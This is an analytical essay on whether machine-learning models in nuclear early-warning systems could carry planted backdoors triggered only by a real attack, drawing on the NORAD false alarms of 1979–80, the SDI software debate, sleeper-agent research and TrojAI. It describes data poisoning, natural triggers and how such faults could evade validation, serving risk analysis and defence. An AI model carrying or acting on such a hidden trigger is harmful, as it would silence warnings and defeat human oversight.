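# Dormant backdoors keyed to conditions that occur only in a real nuclear attack

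## The argument and the terms it rests on

A backdoor is a fault that someone deliberately plants in a computer program or machine-learning model to change its behaviour only when a set condition, the trigger, occurs. In most of the backdoors that researchers have built, the trigger is a mark that the attacker adds to the input. In a system that watches for nuclear missiles, the trigger could in principle be a real nuclear attack. Nobody can stage such an attack as a test, so the system might pass every peacetime test and then fail when a real attack came. How seriously to take this possibility depends mostly on how much of a real attack testers can reproduce.

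### What a warning system does

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect a missile attack and report it to national leaders. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the wider network that carries warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that American NC3 alone comprises more than 200 separate systems. Under the doctrine behind American NC3, warning should be "unambiguous, reliable, accurate, timely, survivable, and enduring" (Arms Control Association, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*).

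In the United States and Russia, infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground-based radars then check the flight path. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) describes the American chain. A satellite detection sets off an alert at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado. Analysts there compare it with the radar data and work out where the missile is going. If they believe the threat is real, they alert military and political leaders. Dual phenomenology is the rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles should agree before anyone treats an attack as confirmed. Hruby and Miller estimate that leaders have about 15 minutes to decide in an attack with intercontinental missiles. A leader who wants to launch under attack (to fire before the incoming warheads land) has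 to choose within that time.

The system can report an attack that is not happening (a false alarm, or false positive) or fail to report a real one (a missed attack, or false negative). The best-known false alarm dates from September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report an error because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles and knew that the system was new. According to *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. There is no comparable example of a missed attack, because no early-warning system has ever faced a nuclear attack.

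### How a model learns, and how people test it

Older warning software follows if-then rules that engineers wrote by hand. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers collect many inputs, each labelled with the right answer, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match. The trained model can then give answers on inputs that were not among the examples. What it has learned is stored in those numbers, which are hard to interpret. Avin and Amadae (2019) write in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* that developers can inspect and test the learning procedure, but cannot scrutinise much of the resulting behaviour the way they can scrutinise a list of rules.

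So people resort to testing the model. Validation is the testing they do, before and during service, to judge whether a system is fit for use. Typically, testers keep some examples out of the training, show them to the finished model and count the mistakes. The test distribution is the range of inputs that the tests draw on, together with how often each kind occurs. A low error count is good evidence of how the model will handle similar inputs, but weak evidence of how it will handle others. Learned systems can fail in situations they weren't trained for, which Hruby and Miller call "brittle failure".

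Missile warning has plenty of examples of rocket launches but lacks examples of nuclear attacks. States test missiles regularly, and Hruby and Miller note that data on ballistic-missile launches exist, though developers may have to add simulated data for newer or less tested missiles. Messmer sees the difference between peacetime data and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) makes the more general point about defence systems that testers who cannot cover uncommon scenarios may be unable to finish an adequate evaluation.

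### Backdoors and two kinds of trigger

Suppose a smoke alarm has learned from recordings to tell a fire from burnt toast, and its maker bought the recordings from a supplier. A dishonest supplier could add some recordings of real smoke that also contain a faint, odd scent, and label them "toast". The finished alarm would sound for the inspector's canned smoke and stay silent for burnt toast, as it should. But it would also stay silent during a fire if that scent was in the air, and no inspector would have any reason to test it with the scent.

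The supplier uses data poisoning, which means planting examples in training data so that the model learns a behaviour its owner did not intend. The result is a backdoor. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise describes a system that behaves normally most of the time and fails predictably when triggered. It cites research in which poisoning 0.1% of a language model's training data was enough to create backdoors that lasted through further training. Poisoning is one of several ways to create a backdoor, and an attacker may also alter a finished model directly. The survey *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022) credits Gu and colleagues with the first backdoor attack on deep learning, in 2017.

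The scent is an added trigger, since the arsonist has to bring it. Suppose instead that the supplier had built the alarm to stay silent under a condition that a house fire creates and canned smoke never does. That would be a natural trigger, one that the event itself supplies. The arsonist would not need to bring anything, and an inspector testing with canned smoke would never encounter the trigger.

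Both kinds appear in discussions of military AI. The AI policy researcher Banerjee imagines a drone that works until it detects a particular visual marker on the battlefield, which somebody must put there. He also imagines a coding model that inserts weaknesses when clues in its context indicate it is working on US government software, so the setting is the trigger. A 2024 experiment on sleeper agents (language models trained to behave well until a trigger appears and badly afterwards) used the current year as its trigger, as Miyazono explains in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*.

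The nuclear argument needs a natural trigger that testers cannot, or at least do not, reproduce. That is considerably more demanding than a trigger that merely occurs by itself. The year occurs by itself, for example, but a tester can tell a model that it is any year. Similarly, a smoke alarm maker who suspects its supplier of sabotage can test an alarm by burning down a condemned house with the alarm inside.

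### The four premises

The argument then runs:

1. Someone could give a model in the warning chain a hidden conditional fault.
2. The condition could be something that only a real attack produces.
3. Validation contains no real attack, and simulated attacks lack that condition.
4. Nothing short of the trigger reveals the fault.

If all four hold, the fault would first show itself during the attack.

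This conclusion is only that clean tests carry no information about this one kind of fault, because a model that has it and a model that lacks it would pass equally often. It gives no probability that any such fault exists. If the shared pass rate is *a*, and *p* is the probability of a fault before testing, then the probability after a pass is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*a*), which equals *p*. Someone who put the chance of a planted fault at one in a thousand before a year of clean tests should still put it at one in a thousand afterwards, even if the tests showed a great deal about ordinary errors.

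Premise 1 requires a model in the chain. Handwritten software can also contain a backdoor, but someone reading the code can in principle find the line responsible. Saltini and colleagues expect strategic warning to be one of the main uses of AI in American NC3, and quote the head of US Strategic Command calling AI "central" to its modernisation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, thought that learned systems were too immature for nuclear operations and that risk-averse bureaucracies would probably be slow to adopt them.

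Premises 2 and 3 pull against each other, and this seems to me the weakest joint in the argument.

Whoever plants the fault has no recording of a nuclear attack either, and has to forecast something that a real attack will contain and the defenders' simulations will not. They cannot check that forecast any better than the defenders can check theirs. A wrong forecast can leave the fault dormant during the attack, so that it does no harm, or set it off in peacetime, for instance on a test launch that other sensors report, and crews may notice.

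Premise 3 also has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading is that no simulation could ever contain the condition, which is hard to believe of any condition a planter could specify in advance. The weak reading is that the simulations testers happen to run do not contain it. This is much easier to believe and is enough for the conclusion, but it allows defenders to respond by varying their simulations.

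Premise 4 is a universal negative, so a single counterexample would refute it. Besides testing, defenders can vet the training data, trace where a model came from, or examine its internal numbers for signs of tampering. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists anomaly detection and rigorous checks on training data among the standard precautions. Experiments are needed to determine whether these methods work well enough.

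### Why the danger is silence

A fault triggered only by a real attack cannot raise a false alarm, because an attack is already under way when it acts. It can do harm by suppressing, delaying or understating the warning, so the argument is mainly about missed attacks.

A backdoor designed to fake an attack would need a trigger that occurs when no attack is under way. Such conditions can arise in tests or daily service, and a false alarm is hard to overlook. A grave crisis or a conventional war between nuclear powers is a partial exception, because testers cannot stage one either and leaders would be more likely to believe an alarm at such a time. Hruby and Miller mention both the danger that an adversary subverts signals to hide a launch and the danger that a third party sends fake signals of an incoming attack.

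*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) states that a false negative may make a nuclear first strike more likely to succeed. A missed attack would do the most harm to a state that plans to launch under attack, because that plan depends on warning. A state with missile submarines hidden at sea could still retaliate after the warheads landed. Dual phenomenology protects less against missed attacks than against false alarms. It stops one mistaken channel from confirming an attack, but interpreted strictly, it also lets one silent channel prevent confirmation, although the crews would still see the other channel's report.

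### Seven cases

Seven cases test the premises, though none is an actual instance of the fault. Three of them test premise 1. The false alarms at NORAD in 1979 and 1980 show what inputs a warning system relies on and which checks can catch a faulty part's errors. The Sleeper Agents experiment planted hidden conditional behaviour in language models and then tried to train it away, so it also tests premise 4. A wargame about secret access to an enemy's nuclear command systems bears on the human half of premise 1, which is whether a state with such access would use it.

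The Volkswagen defeat device, software that distinguished emissions tests from ordinary driving, is a precedent for premise 2 and therefore for premise 3. The 1980s dispute over software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence plan, centred on premise 3, because the question was whether anyone could trust a system that nobody could test under real conditions. A 1993 NASA paper calculated how little a run of failure-free tests can prove about very rare failures. The main evidence for premise 4 comes from TrojAI, an American research programme that looked for hidden triggers in trained models without knowing what the triggers were.

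### What the public record holds

The open literature contains no report or demonstration of a backdoor in a nuclear warning model. This is less reassuring than it would be in most fields, because much of NC3 is classified and a state that found such a fault would have good reasons to keep quiet. It is also uncertain how much there is to attack. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) wrote in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* that the extent to which machine learning already plays a significant role in early warning "remains unclear".

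Public evidence of backdoor attacks is also limited outside the nuclear field. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), most publicly disclosed cases of poisoned models are academic proofs of concept or fairly simple attempts, and searches of public model repositories had turned up no coordinated attack on widely deployed AI. These findings are evidence against backdoors being common, but they are weaker evidence against a state having taken its time to plant one in a single closed system.

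The concern has been in print for years, usually in a general form. Horowitz and colleagues named data poisoning as a weakness of machine learning in their 2019 paper on nuclear stability. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, warned of the inherent vulnerabilities of AI systems proposed for early warning. Wehsener and colleagues warned that adversaries might corrupt the datasets on which AI in NC3 relies. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-analysis site, went further and suggested that poisoned data could make military systems misbehave in "potentially undetectable ways". INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, described data poisoning as a major strategic vulnerability but did not refer specifically to missile warning.

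Hruby and Miller come closest to making the full argument. They observe that data poisoning is often hard to detect until the model has made a mistake, and separately that training data for early warning are sparse and tests are limited and expensive. Together, these points cover most of premises 3 and 4. They advised testing rigorously for poisoning before deployment and continuing to validate afterwards, and added that methods for doing so were at a very early stage. Four years later, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2025) reported that participants in a workshop on AI and NC3 knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to bring more AI into nuclear command.

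*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* discusses the possibility that the risks of AI will make decision-makers more careful about where they use algorithms, including in early warning. If that caution kept AI models out of early warning, premise 1 would fail because there would be no model to plant a backdoor in.

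## The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

American command posts twice saw warnings of a Soviet missile attack that was not happening. On 9 November 1979 a simulated attack appeared on live displays, and in June 1980 a faulty chip put false missile counts into NORAD's messages. Both were accidents, and they produced false warnings, the opposite error from a backdoor that silences real ones. But because real crews and computers had to handle what looked like a large attack, the incidents are useful for checking premise 3, which holds that validation contains no real attack and that simulated attacks lack the condition that triggers the fault.

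*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the system worked at the time. It had four command posts: NORAD, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate in Maryland. Infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radar, which watched for missiles launched from submarines, sent their data directly to all four. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed the results to the other three.

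When data looked threatening or ambiguous, duty officers at the command posts first held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had called one by October 1980.

### 9 November 1979

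NORAD's displays showed a mass raid, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles incoming. Staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false and began the procedures for a real attack. SAC and the Pentagon received the same picture, and a senior officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that parts of the picture did not fit a real attack, and that people at NORAD began to notice at about the same time. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected none of the 200 missiles. The conference judged the threat false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

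No nuclear-armed aircraft moved. NORAD did launch ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would command forces in a nuclear war took off without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

According to the Archive's historians, NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the live warning display. They call newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force's chief of staff that four months of tests and analysis had failed to reproduce the exact failure. He could not say whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

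The Defense Department first banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD then got separate computers for testing. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, the off-site test facility cost $16 million and was functionally equivalent to the system in the mountain.

### June 1980

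The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo to Carter, traces three incidents to one component. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it.

At 2:26 in the morning of 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC called NORAD, where staff had no sign of any launch. Within two minutes, SAC's controller nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, since bombers caught on the ground would not survive a real attack. The display cleared, but six minutes after the first false count it showed 2,020 missiles, attributed to the radars that watch for land-based launches. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly already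 landed.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Officers gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real launch would produce, and different command posts were seeing different things. Formally closing the matter took much longer. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack, and this step led Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false count, slightly longer than the roughly 30 minutes an intercontinental missile takes to arrive.

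NORAD then ran its system in the same configuration to find the source. On the afternoon of 6 June the error returned, and SAC's crews started their engines again. A program that NORAD had installed to catch a repeat of the error failed to detect it. GAO later listed the episode among the threat assessment conferences, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day as the alarm, reports that it stayed below that level.

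The investigators blamed an integrated circuit that cost 46 cents. To check that the lines worked, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a filler message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was in the equipment that prepared these messages for sending, after the computers had finished their analysis, and it replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The 2s appeared at random command posts and in random parts of the message. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and never showed a false count, and no one at NORAD could see what it was sending to the others.

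The chip failure bears on premise 1, that someone could put a hidden fault into the warning chain. The chip was not a model and nobody had tampered with it, so its failure is not evidence of how easily an attacker could get in. But it shows that one cheap part, well away from the analysis of sensor data, could change what several command posts saw while the people responsible for the warning saw nothing wrong. A fault at the same point that replaced real counts with zeros would have left NORAD's own screens correct and the others showing zeros, at least for data that reached those command posts only through NORAD. Officers could still have found the mismatch by telephone.

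NORAD and SAC changed several things afterwards:

- Software now traced each message through its preparation, to check that what went out matched what had come in.
- NORAD gained a display of its outgoing messages, and an alarm sounded whenever a message carried missile counts.
- The filler message took on a different format with no space for missile counts.
- SAC's duty officer, who previously had to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack, now had under most conditions to compare NORAD's data with the data arriving directly from the sensors first.

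The new filler format removed one cause of false alarms, but it also ended the constant rehearsal of the attack message that the old line check had provided. After the change, that message had to be tested deliberately. False warnings continued, and in 1985 GAO found that "the false events have not stopped".

### What the peacetime record holds

Premise 3 is easier to judge with a list of what warning systems do see in peacetime, which is more than one might expect.

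- Test launches. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the Soviet Union made about 50 to 60 a year. Officers dismissed them quickly, mostly because the missiles were heading in harmless directions.
- Launches on ambiguous courses. In March 1980 a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands included a missile whose possible landing area took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported. It led to a threat assessment conference.
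- Space launches and debris. NORAD tracked satellites from launch to re-entry. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".
- Missiles fired in conventional wars, such as the Iraqi Scuds that American satellites tracked in 1991. These are hostile launches, though of short-range missiles at distant targets.
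- Natural events that resemble launches, and equipment faults. NORAD's spokesmen thought that computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.
- Exercises, including simulated mass attacks.

Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, when there were about twelve a day. Another 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 dealt with possible threats to North America.

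None of those 147 possible threats was an attack. A system that detected every launch correctly but always concluded "no attack" would have been right all 147 times. Daily service is therefore good evidence that the sensors detect launches and that the crews can explain most of them, but it gives almost no evidence of whether the system would recognise an attack. That evidence can come only from simulations, because the record includes no large nuclear attack.

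### What a simulated attack tests

The November 1979 false alarm was an unplanned test with an attack scenario, and in one respect it was a better test than most because the crews did not know it was a simulation. Planned exercises usually follow a script, written months ahead, in which political tension builds up to nuclear war, according to *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a 2018 War on the Rocks article by Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley of the National Defense University faculty. They observed that many watch-standers do not believe in a surprise attack and treat even no-notice drills as an obligation of the job.

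The simulated data entered the warning system after the sensors. The computers, displays, alerting procedures and crews responded as they would have to a real attack. This ruled out one sort of failure, a warning chain that could not display a mass raid, but it did not test the satellites or radars.

If a model sits downstream and receives only the simulated feed, a planted fault will act during the exercise whenever the simulation contains its trigger, and testers will see a missed attack. That counts against the strong reading of premise 3, on which no simulation could ever contain the trigger. The 1979 computers accepted the simulation as real, but this is weak evidence that it had no detectable differences from a real attack, because nobody had written those computers a check for such differences. A model that learns from examples may pick up differences that its developers never noticed.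 The incident therefore gives only limited support to the claim, which came up in the missile-defence dispute of the 1980s, that a computer cannot tell a simulation from the real thing.

It also matters what other data the model receives. Officers dismissed the apparent attack in under six minutes largely because they could compare the display with satellite and radar data. A model that combined all these feeds could make the same comparison. An exercise that supplied only some of its inputs would then test it on a situation that no real attack could produce, and a clean result would be weak evidence that the model had no backdoor. Testers would have to feed a consistent attack into every input at once, as near to the sensors as possible, and vary it between runs. This would be expensive but doesn't look impossible, so I think the weak reading of premise 3, that testers may in practice run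 simulations that leave out the condition, is the one that matters.

The off-site facility set up in response to the 1979 false alarm let NORAD run attack scenarios, including stress tests, without alarming anyone, which probably meant more and harder tests. But those tests ran on a copy, so anyone relying on a pass has to assume that the copy matches the live system.

The faults were also hard to reproduce. Hartinger's board never reproduced the failure of November 1979. After the error of 3 June recurred on 6 June, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail in tests. The comparison with a backdoor is loose, because these faults were accidental and intermittent, whereas a backdoor would presumably respond reliably to its trigger. Still, the investigators struggled even though they knew that a fault existed, roughly where it was and what it had done, and testers looking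 for a dormant backdoor would know none of this.

Shanahan, a retired American general writing for the Arms Control Association, is more pessimistic about simulation in general. He argues that no current modelling or simulation can capture the complexity of nuclear command and communications in a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are crucial but not enough.

### Two kinds of sensor, one model

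Dual phenomenology was already an old principle in 1979. Hart and Goldwater called it a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the American warning system. A natural event that fools an infrared satellite is unlikely to fool a radar at the same moment.

This rule did settle the false alarms, but not in the situation usually used to justify it, where one sensor reports an attack and the other doesn't. In November 1979 and June 1980 neither kind of sensor had reported anything. The false attack existed only in the processed data, and officers caught it because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. Brown credited these "direct paths" from sensors to users. Officers without such a path had to rely on the telephone. For example, SAC could not directly check the radars that supposedly reported 2,020 missiles on 3 June, because those radars sent their data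 only to NORAD.

This is the protection that a single model could remove. Suppose that each of two sensors misses a real attack with probability *m*, independently of the other, and that crews treat a report from either one as a warning. Both must fail for the attack to go unseen, so the probability of a miss is *m*². With *m* at 5%, that is 0.25%. Now suppose that both sensors feed one model, that crews see only its verdict, and that there is a probability *q* that the model contains a fault which silences it in a real attack. The probability of a miss becomes

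*q* + (1 − *q*)*m*²

With *q* at 1%, this is about 1.25%, five times as high. Better sensors cannot bring it below *q*. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has an estimate of *q*, but the same relationship holds for any values. Two independent sensors make independent errors, but passing both through one model adds an error they share.

Requiring sensors to agree makes misses more likely even without a fault. If both sensors must report before crews accept an attack, the probability of a miss in the same example is 2*m* − *m*², or 9.75%. The War on the Rocks article describes this problem in the sensors that detect nuclear explosions, where the chance of a report falls as the software requires more sensors to agree. Insiders call this "the silent sensor syndrome."

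This doesn't rule out using a model to combine sensor data. If crews also keep the separate feeds, a compromised model is only one source of information among several, as NORAD's computers were in 1979. The danger is that the model's combined assessment replaces the feeds, or that crews under time pressure rely on it without checking them.

China may be closer to that arrangement than the United States. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom, two students at the University of California, Berkeley, review Chinese military writing and conclude that China's system "likely lacks" dual phenomenology safeguards, even though the country now has both infrared satellites and large warning radars. They cite several studies by researchers connected to the Chinese military who combine data from many sensors into one machine-learned judgement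 to recognise missiles faster. They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers, unlike their American counterparts, worried mainly about false negatives.

The evidence is indirect. Research papers show what engineers are trying, and a rule about when to believe a warning would more likely appear in secret procedures than in journals. Richter and Tom write that a high-confidence assessment is difficult and that fusing data does not prove that the rule is absent. They name some signs that would change their minds, such as separate algorithms that each assess data from one type of sensor. A defender worried about a backdoor would want roughly the same design.

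The Chinese priorities they describe favor a system that avoids missed attacks by quickly combining all its sensor data. Such a system would be better at avoiding ordinary misses than a two-sensor rule, but it would have less to fall back on if someone had planted a fault in the part that combines the data.

### Why doubt helps with only one kind of error

Both episodes reassured American officials because people had caught the machines' errors. Brown told Carter that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. But Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that officials had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof, and that false warnings could have been far more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a crisis with Moscow.

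Even if the officials were right about false alarms, the lesson does not apply to missed attacks. People can check a false alarm. On 3 June the officers could compare numbers, call other command posts and consult sensors, and each check gave them another reason to doubt the warning. In a missed attack, every screen may be clear, and then nobody has a reason to call the other command posts. Evidence of the attack might still arrive from a source outside the faulty part, but crews would then have to disbelieve a system that is reporting nothing, and their experience with false alarms would lead them to doubt the evidence instead.

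In June 1980, officers rejected the warning because one display disagreed with others and because NORAD saw nothing. If a backdoor had silenced a model at NORAD during a real attack, SAC might face a similar situation, with a worrying report from one source and NORAD staff saying by telephone that they saw nothing. Officers who had learned from 1980 that disagreement means a malfunction would be inclined to dismiss the report. SAC's new instruction to compare sources before alerting the bombers was sensible after two needless alerts in four days, but it also made a single report less likely to trigger an alert.

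In a June 1980 memo, the Department of Defense expressed determination not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first, but did not answer the question. The best historical case of a dismissed warning is from the morning of 7 December 1941, when two privates at a radar in Hawaii saw the largest group of aircraft that one of them had ever seen on the screen. They tested the equipment, found nothing wrong and reported the sighting. Headquarters told them it was a flight of friendly bombers, and the attack on Pearl Harbor began within minutes.

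### AI in early warning today

Public accounts differ on how much AI nuclear warning systems use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, including officials, who broadly agreed that AI is already part of nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing. Seven months after the workshop, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command and communications systems.

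Much of this disagreement is probably about definitions. The workshop's participants were counting "classic AI", meaning programs that follow rules, such as those that fuse data from several command centres for tactical early warning. They thought the United States was "likely exploring" machine learning and did not know whether it was considering generative models. They added that much of the American system is too old to run modern AI. If they are right, the current American chain is a poor target for this kind of backdoor, because engineers can read rules line by line. Shanahan expects AI to enter these systems over the next decade.

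The workshop's participants placed early warning among the lower-stakes uses of AI. That seems reasonable for rule-based data fusion with people checking the results, but much less so for a learned model that would have to recognise an attack it had never seen. The participants also concluded that AI is riskiest where the stakes are high and real data is scarce, a description that fits the learned model's task fairly well.

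How much any warning system relies on simulated data is not public. Developers would have to simulate data for a mass attack. If they used the same team's simulations for both training and testing, a good score would mainly show that the model had learned the simulation. An error or planted example in the shared data could go undetected in both stages.

Official commitments focus on the launch decision. In a 2022 working paper, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, though Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. Similar wording appeared in a draft of an American-led political declaration on military AI, but not in the final version. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.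 Russia is now the only one of the five main nuclear powers that has not made such a statement. The commander of US Strategic Command told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate" to human authority.

These are political statements, and the Federation's workshop found no agreed understanding of what they require in practice. They are meant to prevent a machine from starting a war by mistake. The word "informing" in the 2022 paper could extend to early warning, and a strict reading might oblige the three governments to keep people looking directly at the sensor data. A promise that covers only the launch decision would not help if warning systems missed an attack, because the humans in control would not know they had a decision to make.

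## The Strategic Defense Initiative software dispute

In the 1980s American computer scientists argued publicly about how much simulated attacks could prove about a proposed missile defence that nobody could try out before a nuclear war. In March 1983 President Reagan had called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored a network of sensors and weapons, many of them on satellites, that would shoot down Soviet missiles at several points between launch and landing. The Pentagon created the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run the programme. The United States never built the network, so events never settled who was right about the software.

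Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, wrote that the Initiative's software would have to give rapid and reliable warning of an attack and work out where it came from and which targets it threatened. The software would also have to track each missile, tell warheads from decoys, assign and steer the weapons, and judge whether each shot had succeeded.

### Parnas's argument

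David Parnas had researched software engineering for more than 20 years, including more than eight years on software for military aircraft, and had not previously objected to defence work. He served on SDIO's panel on computing for battle management until June 1985, when he resigned and submitted eight short essays explaining why nobody would be able to trust the software.

He began with software in general. Most traditional engineering deals with things that change smoothly. A slightly heavier load bends a beam slightly more, so an engineer who has tested a few loads can trust the beam with loads in between. In a program, though, a tiny change in input can lead to completely different behavior, so testing one input gives little certainty about similar ones. Testers can't try every input either. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress, quotes a calculation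 that checking every sum on an eight-digit calculator, at one a second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

Parnas wrote that, in practice, programmers make software reliable by trial and error. They write it, test it, fix it and release it once new errors turn up slowly enough, and then users find more. He thought several steps of this process would fail for missile defence.

The first was that nobody would know the targets' characteristics in advance. Software for aiming weapons relies on assumptions about the enemy's missiles to recognise a target and filter out noise, and the Soviet Union could change some of the missiles' characteristics on the day of battle. The defenders would not know the state of their own equipment either, since the attack would destroy or jam some of it. Parnas had seen software cope well with broken parts only where breakdowns were predictable, rare and independent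 of each other, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear war.

After even a minor change to a military aircraft's software, engineers test it on the ground and then in flight, in conditions close to battle, and errors still turn up in combat. Nobody could test the software for a defence against a mass missile attack under similarly realistic conditions.

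Parnas described programmers flying to Navy ships by helicopter to debug software, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. But a missile war would be over before anyone could find an error, let alone fix it.

David Parnas concluded of the Strategic Defense Initiative software that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". This leaves open the possibility that the software might work. The argument about dormant backdoors has the same form, since its conclusion is also that the available tests cannot justify confidence.

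Parnas also considered program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. He gave four reasons why this would not close the gap:

- The programs whose proofs he had seen were well under 500 lines long and did neatly defined mathematical tasks.
- SDI had no specification to prove anything against, and if someone wrote one, it might itself be wrong or incomplete.
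- In 20 years he had seen one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it rested on extremely unrealistic assumptions.
- Long proofs that nobody but their author reads tend to contain mistakes.

The missing specification is the most serious of these problems. Better proof tools might handle longer programs, but they would not help anyone determine how the software should respond to an unknown attack.

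Parnas was also unimpressed by artificial intelligence. He most distrusted programs that copied experts' rules of thumb, and he doubted that the needed experts existed, since he knew of no human who could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. Models that learn from examples do not need experts' rules, but their examples of a mass attack would have to be simulated.

### The replies

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, drafted two statements against Parnas and other critics in the summer of 1985. His *Computing for SDI* (1985) argues that no law of computer science prevents people from making a program reliable without testing it in war. He wrote that many existing programs contain parts for emergencies that are too dangerous or expensive to stage. Programmers can make those parts reliable by building simulated environments more demanding than they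 expect reality to be, and by proving parts of a program correct and having a computer check the proofs. He also argued that critics could not say how large the SDI program would be, because nobody had yet chosen the sensors and weapons, and that a defence did not have to be perfect to deter an attack.

McCarthy's main example was the program AT&T used when it moved the telephone network to electronic switching. He said it worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. His *Statement on SDI* (1985), the shorter second draft, concedes that experience with large projects is mixed and says that the possibilities of proof and simulation "have not been fully explored".

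McCarthy was right that Parnas had no theorem. *Science* magazine had reported Parnas as saying that software reliability has "inherent limitations", and McCarthy's reply is a good answer to that but a weaker one to the claim about confidence. A program can be reliable without anyone having good grounds to say so, and a government needs those grounds when deciding whether to depend on it.

The telephone example is also less helpful than it looks. In a letter to Congress quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, people who designed and maintained AT&T's switching systems wrote that new equipment rarely performed reliably when first connected to the network, despite rigorous tests, and that new software arrived with about one error per thousand lines. The network kept working because engineers could predict its traffic, reroute calls around a failed switching centre and put the old system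 back while they repaired the new one.

A second reply, from the Eastport Study Group, which advised SDIO in 1985, concerned the design. The group agreed that software of this size would contain errors. It proposed to limit the damage by splitting the defence into many battle groups, each with its own sensors and weapons, that would fight largely on their own and send only summaries upward. It estimated that if the groups did not share tracking data while the enemy missiles were still climbing, the defence would need only about 20% more interceptors. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that nobody had released the analysis behind this figure. Even so, the proposal is a serious answer to Parnas, because much of his pessimism came from the system's size and the number of connections within it.

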